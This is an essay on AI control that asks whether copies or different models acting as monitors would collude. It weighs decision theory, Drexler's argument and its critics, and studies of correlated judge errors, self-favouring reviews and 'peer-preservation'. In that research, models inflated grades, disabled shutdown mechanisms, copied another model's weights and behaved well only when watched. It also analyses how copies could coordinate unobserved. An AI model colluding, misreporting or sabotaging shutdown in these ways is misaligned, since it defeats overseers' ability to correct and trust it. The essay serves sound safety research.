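The best argument for evidential reasoning is that two copies that reason this way and expect to match get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which a person's exact double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird in his own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's act. He grants that it isn't real causation but holds that it is just as good at making sure things get done. He thinks Lewis failed to accept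 the force of his own argument about replicas.

Lewis drew the opposite conclusion. In his story, whether a prisoner gets his million doesn't depend on whether he takes his own thousand, so taking it always leaves him a thousand dollars richer. Lewis thought this was true however alike the prisoners were. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he describes the disagreement as being about which conditional sentences matter. People who leave the thousand rely on the sentence "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which is probably true of them. Those who take it reply that they have a choice only about the thousand, not the million. On this view, a copy that stays silent gives up a reward merely to receive good news about the other copy.

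Under another family of theories, often called logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Exact copies in the same position would then stay silent, as they would under evidential reasoning.

A developer needs to know how its model reasons more than it needs to know which theory is right, because an arrangement that works on causal reasoners can fail on models that reason differently. For example, when the reward and the punishment were both 60 and the bribe was 50, each of Kofman and Lawarrée's two auditors did better by reporting, whatever the other did. But two auditors who treat their own choices as evidence about each other's would take the bribe once they thought they were more than about 58 per cent likely to choose the same action. If *p* is the probability that they match, taking the bribe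 is worth 60*p* − 10 and reporting is worth 60 − 60*p*.

Raising the reward for a lone informant works less well the more often copies expect to make the same choice. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the developer has to raise the 5 to more than 18 if the copies expect to match 90 per cent of the time, and to more than 198 at 99 per cent. This is because a copy that expects to match almost never expects to be the only one to inform. The developer can offer smaller rewards if it also gives them to copies that both inform. If each gets slightly more than 3 when both report the truth, informing is better even for exact copies. But the developer then loses the main advantage of Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme, in which honest auditors cost nothing beyond their wages.

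The 5/7 threshold is also easy to misuse, because a high rate of matching supports silence only if a copy that stayed silent could expect the other to stay silent too. Suppose two copies each inform nine times in ten, at random and independently. They match 82 per cent of the time, which is well above 5/7. But if one stays silent, the other is still 90 per cent likely to inform, so silence is worth only 0.3 and informing is worth 1.4. Lewis noted that if two people resemble each other only in tending to choose at random, both ways of reasoning recommend informing.

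### What language models have done

In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested how language models reason about these cases. Some questions, such as what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case, had answers that every decision theorist would accept. Others asked for the model's own view on disputed points. Models from several companies differed considerably in their views, but those that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory. Each model's views were also fairly consistent across different kinds of question.

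If the tendency continues in stronger models, rewards that depend on copies betraying each other will become less reliable. But the evidence is indirect, because the models were giving opinions about written problems. A model that endorses silence in a philosophical example may still report a violation when instructed to. The association also comes from comparing different companies' models, so it could reflect differences in the companies' training data.

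Results from ordinary games are mixed. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had models play simple two-player games for several rounds. GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where it protected its own interests and never cooperated again after a single betrayal. It did worse in the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different option. When its partner alternated between the two options, which would have been fair to both, GPT-4 often kept choosing the one it preferred. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing. So GPT-4 could use a prediction about its partner but didn't reliably make one unprompted.

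In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues put copies of a model into groups, paired them at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each copy remembered only its own recent rounds, but the groups settled on a single name without anyone directing them. The copies could slowly exchange information because they saw their partners' choices after each round. Two copies that meet only once, through a single transcript, can't exchange information this way.

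All three experiments used models that developers have since replaced with far more capable ones, so GPT-4's trouble with the battle of the sexes may be weak evidence of how a monitor in use today would behave.

### What copies cannot easily settle in silence

Some kinds of collusion need much less coordination than others. A monitor can collude by recognising a violation and not reporting it, without knowing when other copies will act or even that they exist. Copies that attack together have to agree on a time, divide the work and trust each other to carry it out.

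Schelling's respondents could settle on noon because they knew the day of the meeting and could all look at a clock. A copy may not know the date, and it may begin its task hours before or after the others. It could instead wait for a signal, such as news that the developer is about to retire the model, but each copy would have to see the signal and interpret it in the same way. If ten copies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, all ten act together only about 35 per cent of the time. Copies that tend to make the same mistakes would do better, because they would usually all act or all wait.

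Different inputs also weaken the argument from similarity. Lewis imagined a replica placed in a replica of his own predicament. An agent repairing a database and a monitor reading its transcript are in different predicaments. The agent has to decide whether to break a rule before it knows what the monitor will do, while the monitor decides afterwards and can see what the agent did. The monitor then learns nothing new about the agent's choice from its own, so the calculation with 5/7 no longer applies to it directly. The agent can still ask what it would do in the monitor's place, but the monitor's instructions may lead a copy to an answer the agent does not foresee. Coordination is easier for agents in the same role, and some have already broken a rule in parallel without discussing it.

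Copies that do not communicate also cannot check on each other. The two auditors who expected to work together for years could keep quiet because each would notice a betrayal and end the arrangement. A copy that stays silent may never learn whether its partner did too, so it cannot punish a betrayal. It also cannot make promises, as the commanders in Sudan could, even if those promises were worth little. These limits matter most for self-interested copies, because copies that share a goal each have their own reason to stay silent and need no assurance from the others.

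A developer can exploit these limits by restricting what passes between copies, withholding the time, and varying their inputs so that a signal reaches only some of them. It can also save the state of a copy partway through a task and run it again many times with small changes, to see whether it reports a violation in some versions and hides it in others. A president could not rerun a conversation with the signals officer in this way. But withholding the date or internet access makes an agent less useful for most work.

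### Would different models collude too?

The obvious precaution is to have different models watch each other. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has argued that this could work even with AI systems far more intelligent than people. He published the argument in 2019, in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

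Drexler listed conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier or harder. He was answering a common assumption among safety researchers that very intelligent systems would inevitably collude against people, which would make having them check each other pointless.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | a few systems are enough | many systems must take part |
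| Effect of a refusal | the plot can succeed without everyone | one refusal ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share a history and goals | they have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | any two can exchange information | information passes through few, limited channels |
| Repetition | they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | they decide once and see little |
| Knowledge | all of them know these facts | they lack knowledge of their situation |

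He observed that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the arrangements in the right-hand column, because several different systems produce better proposals than one and different critics catch more errors. In the organisation he recommends, some AI systems compete to propose plans, others criticise the plans, people choose among them, and specialised systems carry out or monitor the work. If one honest critic can expose a deceptive answer, a system considering deception has to count on every critic to cooperate.

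Copies of one model that supervise each other do badly on several rows of the table, because they are as similar as systems can be and an agent often has to get past only one monitor. They can do well on communication and repetition if the developer keeps them apart and starts each one afresh. Drexler said that developers should often treat several copies as a single source of information, but he thought limited communication, the lack of a shared clock and repeated tests from a saved state could still restrain them. His critics agreed that copies were dangerous, and some went further. One objected that copies would have no reason to betray each other if they reasoned broadly enough about what their choices implied, and that nobody knew how to build a model that would treat its copy as a stranger.

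Drexler argues that some arrangements of AI systems would not collude, contrary to the view that all would. He points out that an example of an arrangement that fails does not refute this claim. A critic answered that developers have to choose among the arrangements they can build, so they need to know how likely each is to fail. Both points are reasonable. Drexler's argument gives developers a reason to look for a safe arrangement, but it can't show whether the one they are running is safe. It also concerned systems that answer questions and whose inputs people control, whereas agents that work on the open internet have many more ways to reach each other.

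The main reply is that different goals would not stop very intelligent systems from cooperating. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can) mentions the two usual arguments for this, that the systems might coordinate by reasoning about each other's decisions, as copies do, or that they might establish trust by inspecting each other's code. It finds both plausible but says neither is needed to conclude that such systems would ally. Some critics add that people would be left out of the alliance because they cannot predict the systems well enough to be reliable partners.

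Two AI systems can also have different goals without having opposed ones. Suppose each system values getting its own way at 100 and any other outcome at 0. A joint attempt to take control has a 20 per cent chance of success, after which a coin toss decides which system prevails. Joining the attempt is worth 10 to each system, so a reward of 5 for informing is too small. Joining becomes worthless only if each system dislikes the other's victory as much as it values its own. Drexler's critics doubted that anyone could give two modern models such exactly opposed goals.

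His defenders replied that such an alliance would be temporary, since each partner would turn on the other as soon as it could win alone. Burhan and Hemedti did eventually go to war with each other, but only four years after Bashir was overthrown. The defenders also saw no reason to assume that the machines would always ally with each other. A system that predicts a stronger one would cheat it might side with people instead, especially if its goals partly agree with theirs.

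The effect of adding watchers is also less certain than the table suggests. One critic noted that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it harder to stop a rebel from gathering enough support. Adding systems helps the developer if each one can block a plot alone, but if any five out of a hundred could carry it out, another hundred gives the plot more potential members. An intermediate view is that a large, carefully designed group might be safe, but two very capable systems checking each other with few restrictions would almost certainly collude. The two-system case is closer to the common arrangement of one agent and one monitor.

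Another objection is that surveillance trains the wrong skills, because a system meant to detect other systems' deceptions has to learn how AI systems think and deceive. Some of Drexler's critics would prefer to build systems that never think about other minds, with an alarm that sounds if they start. That approach would rule out most of the AI monitors that developers now use.

### Loyal or disloyal together

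Drexler's proposal depends on systems that really differ, but Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that developers are unlikely to have them. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one will run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Other organisations will mostly buy access to an existing model. Those that build their own will imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if a company uses one model to help build the next, the new model may well inherit the old one's faults.

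He concluded that advanced AI systems would probably either all be aligned, pursuing what their developers intended, or all be misaligned, pursuing something else. He also expected misaligned systems to coordinate easily and to wait until they could all act at once, so people would get no early warning from a single failed attempt.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He expected developers to use similar methods but to train their systems further for different tasks, which he thought could affect whether a system was aligned. He also noted that people are built very similarly and still fail to strike bargains, and that even identical systems could have selfish goals. Hubinger replied that further training of a sufficiently general model mostly changes which task it does, not its underlying aims. He accepted that systems might have selfish goals, especially on behalf of different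 users, but still expected them to vary much less than people do.

The disagreement matters for mutual surveillance because, if an agent and its monitor are always loyal or disloyal together, the monitor does not reduce the danger from disloyalty. The president likewise gained nothing from extra watchers who all failed together.

Such a monitor can still be useful against misconduct with other causes. For example, an agent that reads a web page containing a hacker's hidden instructions may start sending him its employer's files. The monitor has the same training but a different task, and it may never see the page, so it has a good chance of noticing that files are leaving the company.

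## Do AI monitors miss the same things, and does variety help?

A monitor that isn't protecting the agent can still miss the files leaving the company, just as the loyal brigadier missed the colonel's hints. Adding more monitors helps only if they notice what the first one missed. Researchers can study shared mistakes more easily than shared loyalties, because they can give models questions with known answers and count how often the models get the same ones wrong.

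### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose each monitor misses a share *q* of violations. With probability *c*, the monitors all stand or fall together on a violation, so either they all catch it or they all miss it. Otherwise each one catches or misses it independently. The chance that all *n* monitors miss a violation is then

*cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

The president's three watchers were the two extreme cases: *c* was 0 when they failed independently and 1 when they always failed together.

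Suppose that each of three AI monitors misses 10 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of violations get past all three. Even a *c* of 0.1 raises that figure to 1.1 per cent, and a *c* of 0.5 raises it to about 5 per cent. Adding monitors shrinks only the second term of the formula, so the share that gets past all of them cannot fall below *cq*. With *c* at 0.5, thirty monitors would still miss 5 per cent. The developer would do better to halve *q* by improving the monitors, or to halve *c* by making them more different. Either change would cut the joint misses of three monitors to roughly 2.5 per cent.

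In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two monitors' misses, so published error correlations give a rough idea of its value. *c* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two monitors always miss the same cases.

But correlations between pairs of monitors can mislead about the whole group. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 violations out of 100, and any two of them have 5 misses in common. If every pair shares the same 5, no monitor catches those violations. If each pair shares a different 5, every violation is caught by at least one monitor, even though the correlations are the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that, in general, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often the whole group fails at once. A developer who wants that number has to count the joint failures directly.

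### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their agreement is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. For monitors that fit the simple model above, this measure equals *c*.

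Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose differently.

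They then had nine models judge the written answers of other models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, a broader version of the leniency that models show towards their own work. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The link between similarity and score weakened when the researchers accounted for accuracy, but it remained for every judge. One likely reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake itself.

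Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, AI monitors' mistakes will overlap most when developers depend most on those monitors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

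After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Models with the same base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on Hugging Face, agreed 7.6 points more often. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often.

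Using models from different companies does not guarantee that the models differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

These agreement rates suggest that models' errors often have a common cause, since independent errors would rarely match this often. But the rates are not estimates of *c*, because a monitor that only answers yes or no has just one way to miss a violation, so two monitors that both miss it automatically agree.

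### Current models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but researchers found the same pattern in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote of the three was wrong on 6.7 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 1.8 per cent expected from three independent judges of the same accuracy.

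Five small models that anyone can download were right on only 66 per cent of the same pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The strong judges made fewer errors, but those errors were more correlated. Using different companies' models did not help much, since the errors of strong judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google.

Part of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 4 per cent of the pairs, three perfect judges will all appear to fail on the same 4 per cent. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to a tenth of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they did this with the small models, and wrong labels matter more for judges that make few real mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models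 and a different kind of automated judge, but could not establish whether these came from similar training, unwritten grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

Larger groups also fail together more often than chance would predict. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. With so few joint failures the true rate is uncertain, but it limits how accurate any vote can be, because a vote can only choose among answers that some model has given. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one. In about half of these shared errors, the judges saw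 a contradiction where there was none.

Human watchers seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The gap is large, though the models were old by then and forecasting is not monitoring. The president's three officers would probably have differed more in what they missed than three models from different companies would.

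Copies of one model make even more similar errors than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of questions, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Asking the same model again removes the random part of its error but not the part it repeats every time.

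The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product data and found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that models from the same family shared more errors on one dataset but fewer on another. A monitor from a different family is therefore probably somewhat better than a copy, but how much better depends on the task.

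### Do more models catch more?

Combining models should help if they make different mistakes, but a simple majority vote often fails to beat the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tried every group of three from a pool of models and found that a majority vote beat the group's best member in only about 10 per cent of groups.

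Monitors don't have to vote, however. The formula for joint misses assumes that one flag is enough to stop the agent or alert a person, so the other monitors can't overrule one that notices a violation. This also produces more false alarms. Independence between monitors reduces joint misses, but it spreads their false alarms over more actions. If each of three monitors wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless actions, independently of the others, together they flag almost 6 per cent. That may be too many for a developer whose reviewers already struggle with thousands of flags a week.

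A more varied panel can also be less skilled. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak judges were barely correlated (0.07), but this is partly because weak judges make so many more mistakes. On the 400 pairs, a mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting alone. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset, where the strong judges did much worse. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found no measurable gain in detection from mixing models of different origins when the monitors were equally skilled.

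### Different evidence

All of these studies gave every model the same material. A developer can also give monitors different evidence, which changes what each can notice. Monitors that share the same evidence encounter the same lie even if the models are very different, as two informants at the same table would.

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on payments. An AI agent proposed to pay a supplier and attached a short written justification. Three records showed the correct account and amount: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. Four small models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) each served as three monitors, one for each record, for a total of twelve. Every monitor also read the justification.

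A monitor could make two kinds of mistake, approving a fraud or blocking a correct payment. Zanolini made many attempts to cause each kind and recorded which monitors failed on the same attempts. After a pilot study, he pre-registered a larger test on 6,560 new cases, meaning that he fixed his predictions and the criteria for judging them before running it.

Monitors that approved a fraud nearly always did so because the record they read was false. A forged invoice fooled the four monitors that read it, whatever model they ran on, but the other eight could still see that the account was wrong. In 99.9 per cent of the fraud cases in the larger test, the monitors that wrongly approved the payment had all read the same source.

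This result follows partly from the design, since a forged invoice cannot directly mislead a monitor that never sees it. Some models could still have resisted a forgery that fooled others, or a persuasive justification could have gotten frauds approved by monitors no matter which source they read, but neither happened reliably.

Mistaken refusals followed a different pattern. Misleading text in the justification could make eight to ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments, across all three sources. All 38 such texts aimed at particular models made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments, while none did this to Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification, the monitors again made few mistakes.

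He also ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and some other models on a sample of the pilot cases, without pre-registering these runs. The three strongest models almost never obeyed misleading text, but a false record fooled them as thoroughly as it fooled the small ones. Opus and Astra gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases, and Argon differed in one. Replacing one of these models with another would have given almost no extra protection against forgery.

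Two monitors that read the same source tended to fail together under attack, while belonging to the same model family made almost no difference. Shared errors on ordinary payments did not predict which monitors would fail together under attack, although there were few ordinary errors to compare. A low error correlation on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, may therefore be a poor guide to whether monitors will fail together when someone is trying to deceive them.

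### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini compared ways of combining the twelve verdicts. His preferred rule allows a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. In the larger test, this rule blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been more accurate, blocked 7.4 per cent. Both let through 0.1 per cent of frauds. A simple majority blocked 57 per cent of correct payments.

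Vote counting does badly because a single threshold has to prevent both wrong payments and blocked correct ones. A forged invoice can produce four wrong approvals, so a rule that gives every monitor one vote must require at least five. But misleading text can leave only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, and the rule then blocks it. The two-source rule can pay on just two approvals because it also checks where they came from.

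Some of the pre-registered predictions failed, including one of the four main ones. Zanolini had expected that, whatever text an attacker used to block correct payments, the monitors still willing to approve would between them have read at least two sources. But one text made ten monitors refuse at least half of the time, and the remaining two, run on Qwen and Gemma, had both read the same source, the invoice. It was impossible to tell from their approvals alone whether a payment was correct and under this attack or a fraud with a forged invoice. Any rule for combining these twelve monitors would therefore either pay some frauds or block correct payments, so none could handle every attack in the test. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, as he had committed to do.

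Adding a thirteenth monitor, an ordinary program that compares the account and amount with the company's record of the supplier, solved the problem for the attacks he measured. The program does not interpret text, so arguments have no effect on it, though a false record can still lead to a wrong result. It still approved correct payments under the attack where the prediction had failed, which provided the second source the rule needed. With the program included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6 per cent of correct payments, compared with 5.8 per cent for the best vote count.

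One such program is not always enough, because an attacker who falsifies the company's record and persuades every model to refuse will still block the payment. By Zanolini's reasoning, three programs reading three independent records would withstand this, because two would still approve after the attacker had falsified one record. He concedes that payments could then do without AI monitors. But a program that compares fields cannot read an email, judge whether a message is honest or decide whether a change to computer code does what the agent claims. Developers want AI monitors mainly for such work, where a second independent record is often harder to find.

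The two-source rule also limits how many payments an overcautious monitor can block. When otherwise correct invoices showed an apparent trace of tampering, Opus 5.5 refused 30 per cent of the payments, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused none. If every monitor had to approve, Opus alone would have blocked that 30 per cent, but under the two-source rule, monitors reading the other records could still approve those payments.

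The exact percentages come from one invented payment task and a small set of models. The general lesson probably applies more widely, because even a capable monitor has little chance of noticing that the record it reads is false. In nearly all the published monitoring designs that Zanolini reviewed, every monitor sees the agent's whole record of actions. Three monitors reading one transcript depend on the same account, some of it in the agent's own words. OpenAI's system, which combines detectors inside the model with investigators that read the transcript, already uses some variety of evidence. For a coding agent, test results or the company's own network logs could add more, as long as the agent can't alter them.

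All the monitors in these experiments were mistaken or deceived, and none was known to be conspiring with the agent. Drexler and his critics disagree about whether different models would conspire, but giving them different evidence would not be enough to stop them. A colluding monitor could read the true record, detect that the account was wrong, and approve the payment anyway. Two such monitors reading different sources would satisfy the two-source rule even if the comparison program refused the payment, because the rule counts only approvals.

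## Do AI systems judge other AI systems honestly?

A monitor that approves a bad action may have failed to notice that it was bad. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same action twice and changing only the circumstances. If the model objects once and approves once, it could recognize the problem. Several experiments from 2026 found models making such inconsistent judgments, in the simplest case approving an action because it was their own.

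### Leniency towards their own work

Coding agents often review their own changes before a person sees them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking for such a review. In the neutral version, a model received an action from the user in a new conversation and rated how correct or risky it was. In the other, the model rated the action in the conversation where it had produced it, either in the same reply or after a follow-up question.

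The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All were more lenient towards their own actions in at least some tasks.

In one task, models repaired bugs in real software, and the software's tests showed which repairs worked. When a model rated repairs in a new conversation, it scored a working repair above a failing one about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated its own repair in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89 per cent when it rated the repair in the same reply. Ratings rose more for failing repairs than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

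The effect was sometimes much larger where safety was at stake. In another task, models had followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files and written insecure code. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when judging it as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after leaking them itself. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer.

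Telling a model that it had written the code hardly changed its rating, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the work, and it often disappeared when another model's work appeared in the same place in the conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs in that position, it separated good from bad as well as it did in the neutral version. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem.

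These results are fairly reassuring about copies that watch each other. A monitor that reads another copy's transcript in a new conversation is close to the neutral version, in which models judged their own repairs almost perfectly. Asking an agent about its own conduct partway through a task is riskier, but tempting because it is simple and saves computing power. But a new conversation does not remove every form of favouritism. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models choosing between several answers preferred their own, perhaps because the wording was familiar.

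The tasks were short, so the effect may differ in agents that work for hours. But the experiment shows that a model can excuse its own misconduct without planning to deceive its developer. If a monitor excuses a copy's misconduct, that therefore does not prove the two share a hidden goal.

### Grading an AI system that may be shut down

A monitor may also go easy on another AI system because of what will happen to that system. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, studied whether a model would act against its task to save another AI system from shutdown. They call this peer-preservation.

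The models acted as critics at OpenBrain, a fictional company. Each critic either graded another AI agent's work or managed the files containing that agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In one task, the critic scored twenty of the agent's answers and had information that the company would shut the agent down if its score fell below a pass mark. The answers were bad enough to fail, so honest scores would have led to a shutdown.

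Nobody asked the critics to prevent this. From a company file or a stored memory, they learned how well they had worked with the agent before. The trust score was 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one.

The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper, which covers eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). The version that journalists reported on in April 2026 did not include Claude Opus 4.5. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* attributed the study to the journal *Science*, apparently by mistake.

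Potter and colleagues found peer-preservation in all eight models. Some critics put deliberate errors in their reports, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied the agent's weights to another server. Others behaved well only when they expected to be monitored. Critics did more to protect agents they had worked well with, but they also protected some they knew to be uncooperative.

The most striking figures are for actions other than grading. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97 per cent. A monitor that can only read a transcript and write a verdict could do neither, but it could inflate a score. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) summarises GPT-5.2's record as moderate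 misreporting and tampering, regardless of its past relationship with the other model, and no copying of weights. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and its notes showed that it did so to lift the agent above the pass mark.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much better for a principal than an inflated grade, because the principal then knows to find another evaluator. A president is in the same position when his guard commander refuses to investigate the colonel.

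The experiments varied how well the critic and the agent had worked together, so the reported differences in these rates concern that history, not loyalty between copies. Dietrich writes that protection is much stronger between models that share an identity, but he gives no figures. As a remedy, he proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads, which he had not tested.

### Loyalty to AI, or something more general?

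Another team repeated the experiments with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In most scenarios, critics again did more to protect agents they had worked well with. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team then reran its original set-up, unchanged, on Gemini 3 Flash and could not reproduce the team's published figures either. Google may have altered the model since then, so the rate of 99.7 per cent may be out of date.

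Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team had not yet studied whether models would protect human employees from dismissal. The replication tested this with four models. It kept the shared history but replaced the AI agent with a human colleague who would lose his job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI agent, with no significant difference.

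This is good evidence against a strong loyalty that AI systems reserve for each other, though the samples were too small to rule out a slight preference. But critics may still inflate scores because they do not want a colleague to suffer. If so, hiding that the colleague is an AI system would not help much. Hiding the consequences of a low score might work better. A developer could have one model grade the work and let a person or an ordinary program decide what to do with the grade.

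Monitors in everyday use are already closer to this arrangement. They usually read the transcript of an agent they have never worked with, and a flag usually leads to a blocked action or a human review. The experiments combined a shared history with a known, drastic consequence, so their rates probably overstate how often an ordinary monitor would protect an agent. The results are more relevant to a system that manages the same group of agents for months and recommends which ones to replace.

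Other results from the replication make it hard to predict how a new model would behave. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their colleagues more than larger ones did. Longer reasoning increased this behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose training stages are public, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct fell only slightly during the later stages of training, from 16.3 to 15.1. But copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so a developer who measured only copying would have thought the training had succeeded.

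Both teams used another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the scores from the critics' reports. The replication team checked fifty of the model's readings by hand. A program can count the traces left by disabling a shutdown mechanism or copying a file, so those rates do not depend on an AI judge's honesty.

Some critics of the research suspect that the models recognised a test. Anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports their argument that the results might reflect the structure of the experiment more than cooperation between AI systems. A model that thinks OpenBrain is fictional may act as a character in such a story would. But recognising a test could also make a model behave better, as some critic models did when they expected monitoring, so the objection does not show that the true rates are lower.

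Potter's team also used two tools that companies build agents with to run the scenario in which a critic could copy weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied them frequently. These tests used realistic software in an unrealistic situation. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier experiments schemed to save themselves mostly when their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Song said that her team's instructions contained no such language, so that explanation does not seem to apply here.

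Potter replied to the critics that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The paper mentions possible causes including role-playing, imitation of training texts, and safety training that has taught models too broad an idea of harm. The Kimi models, at least, did not act by accident. In nearly all the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

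Knowing the cause helps predict when a monitor will shield another agent. If the monitor is playing a part in a story, the behaviour may disappear in routine work. If it has learned too broad an idea of harm, it may shield an agent whenever it knows that an honest report would hurt someone.

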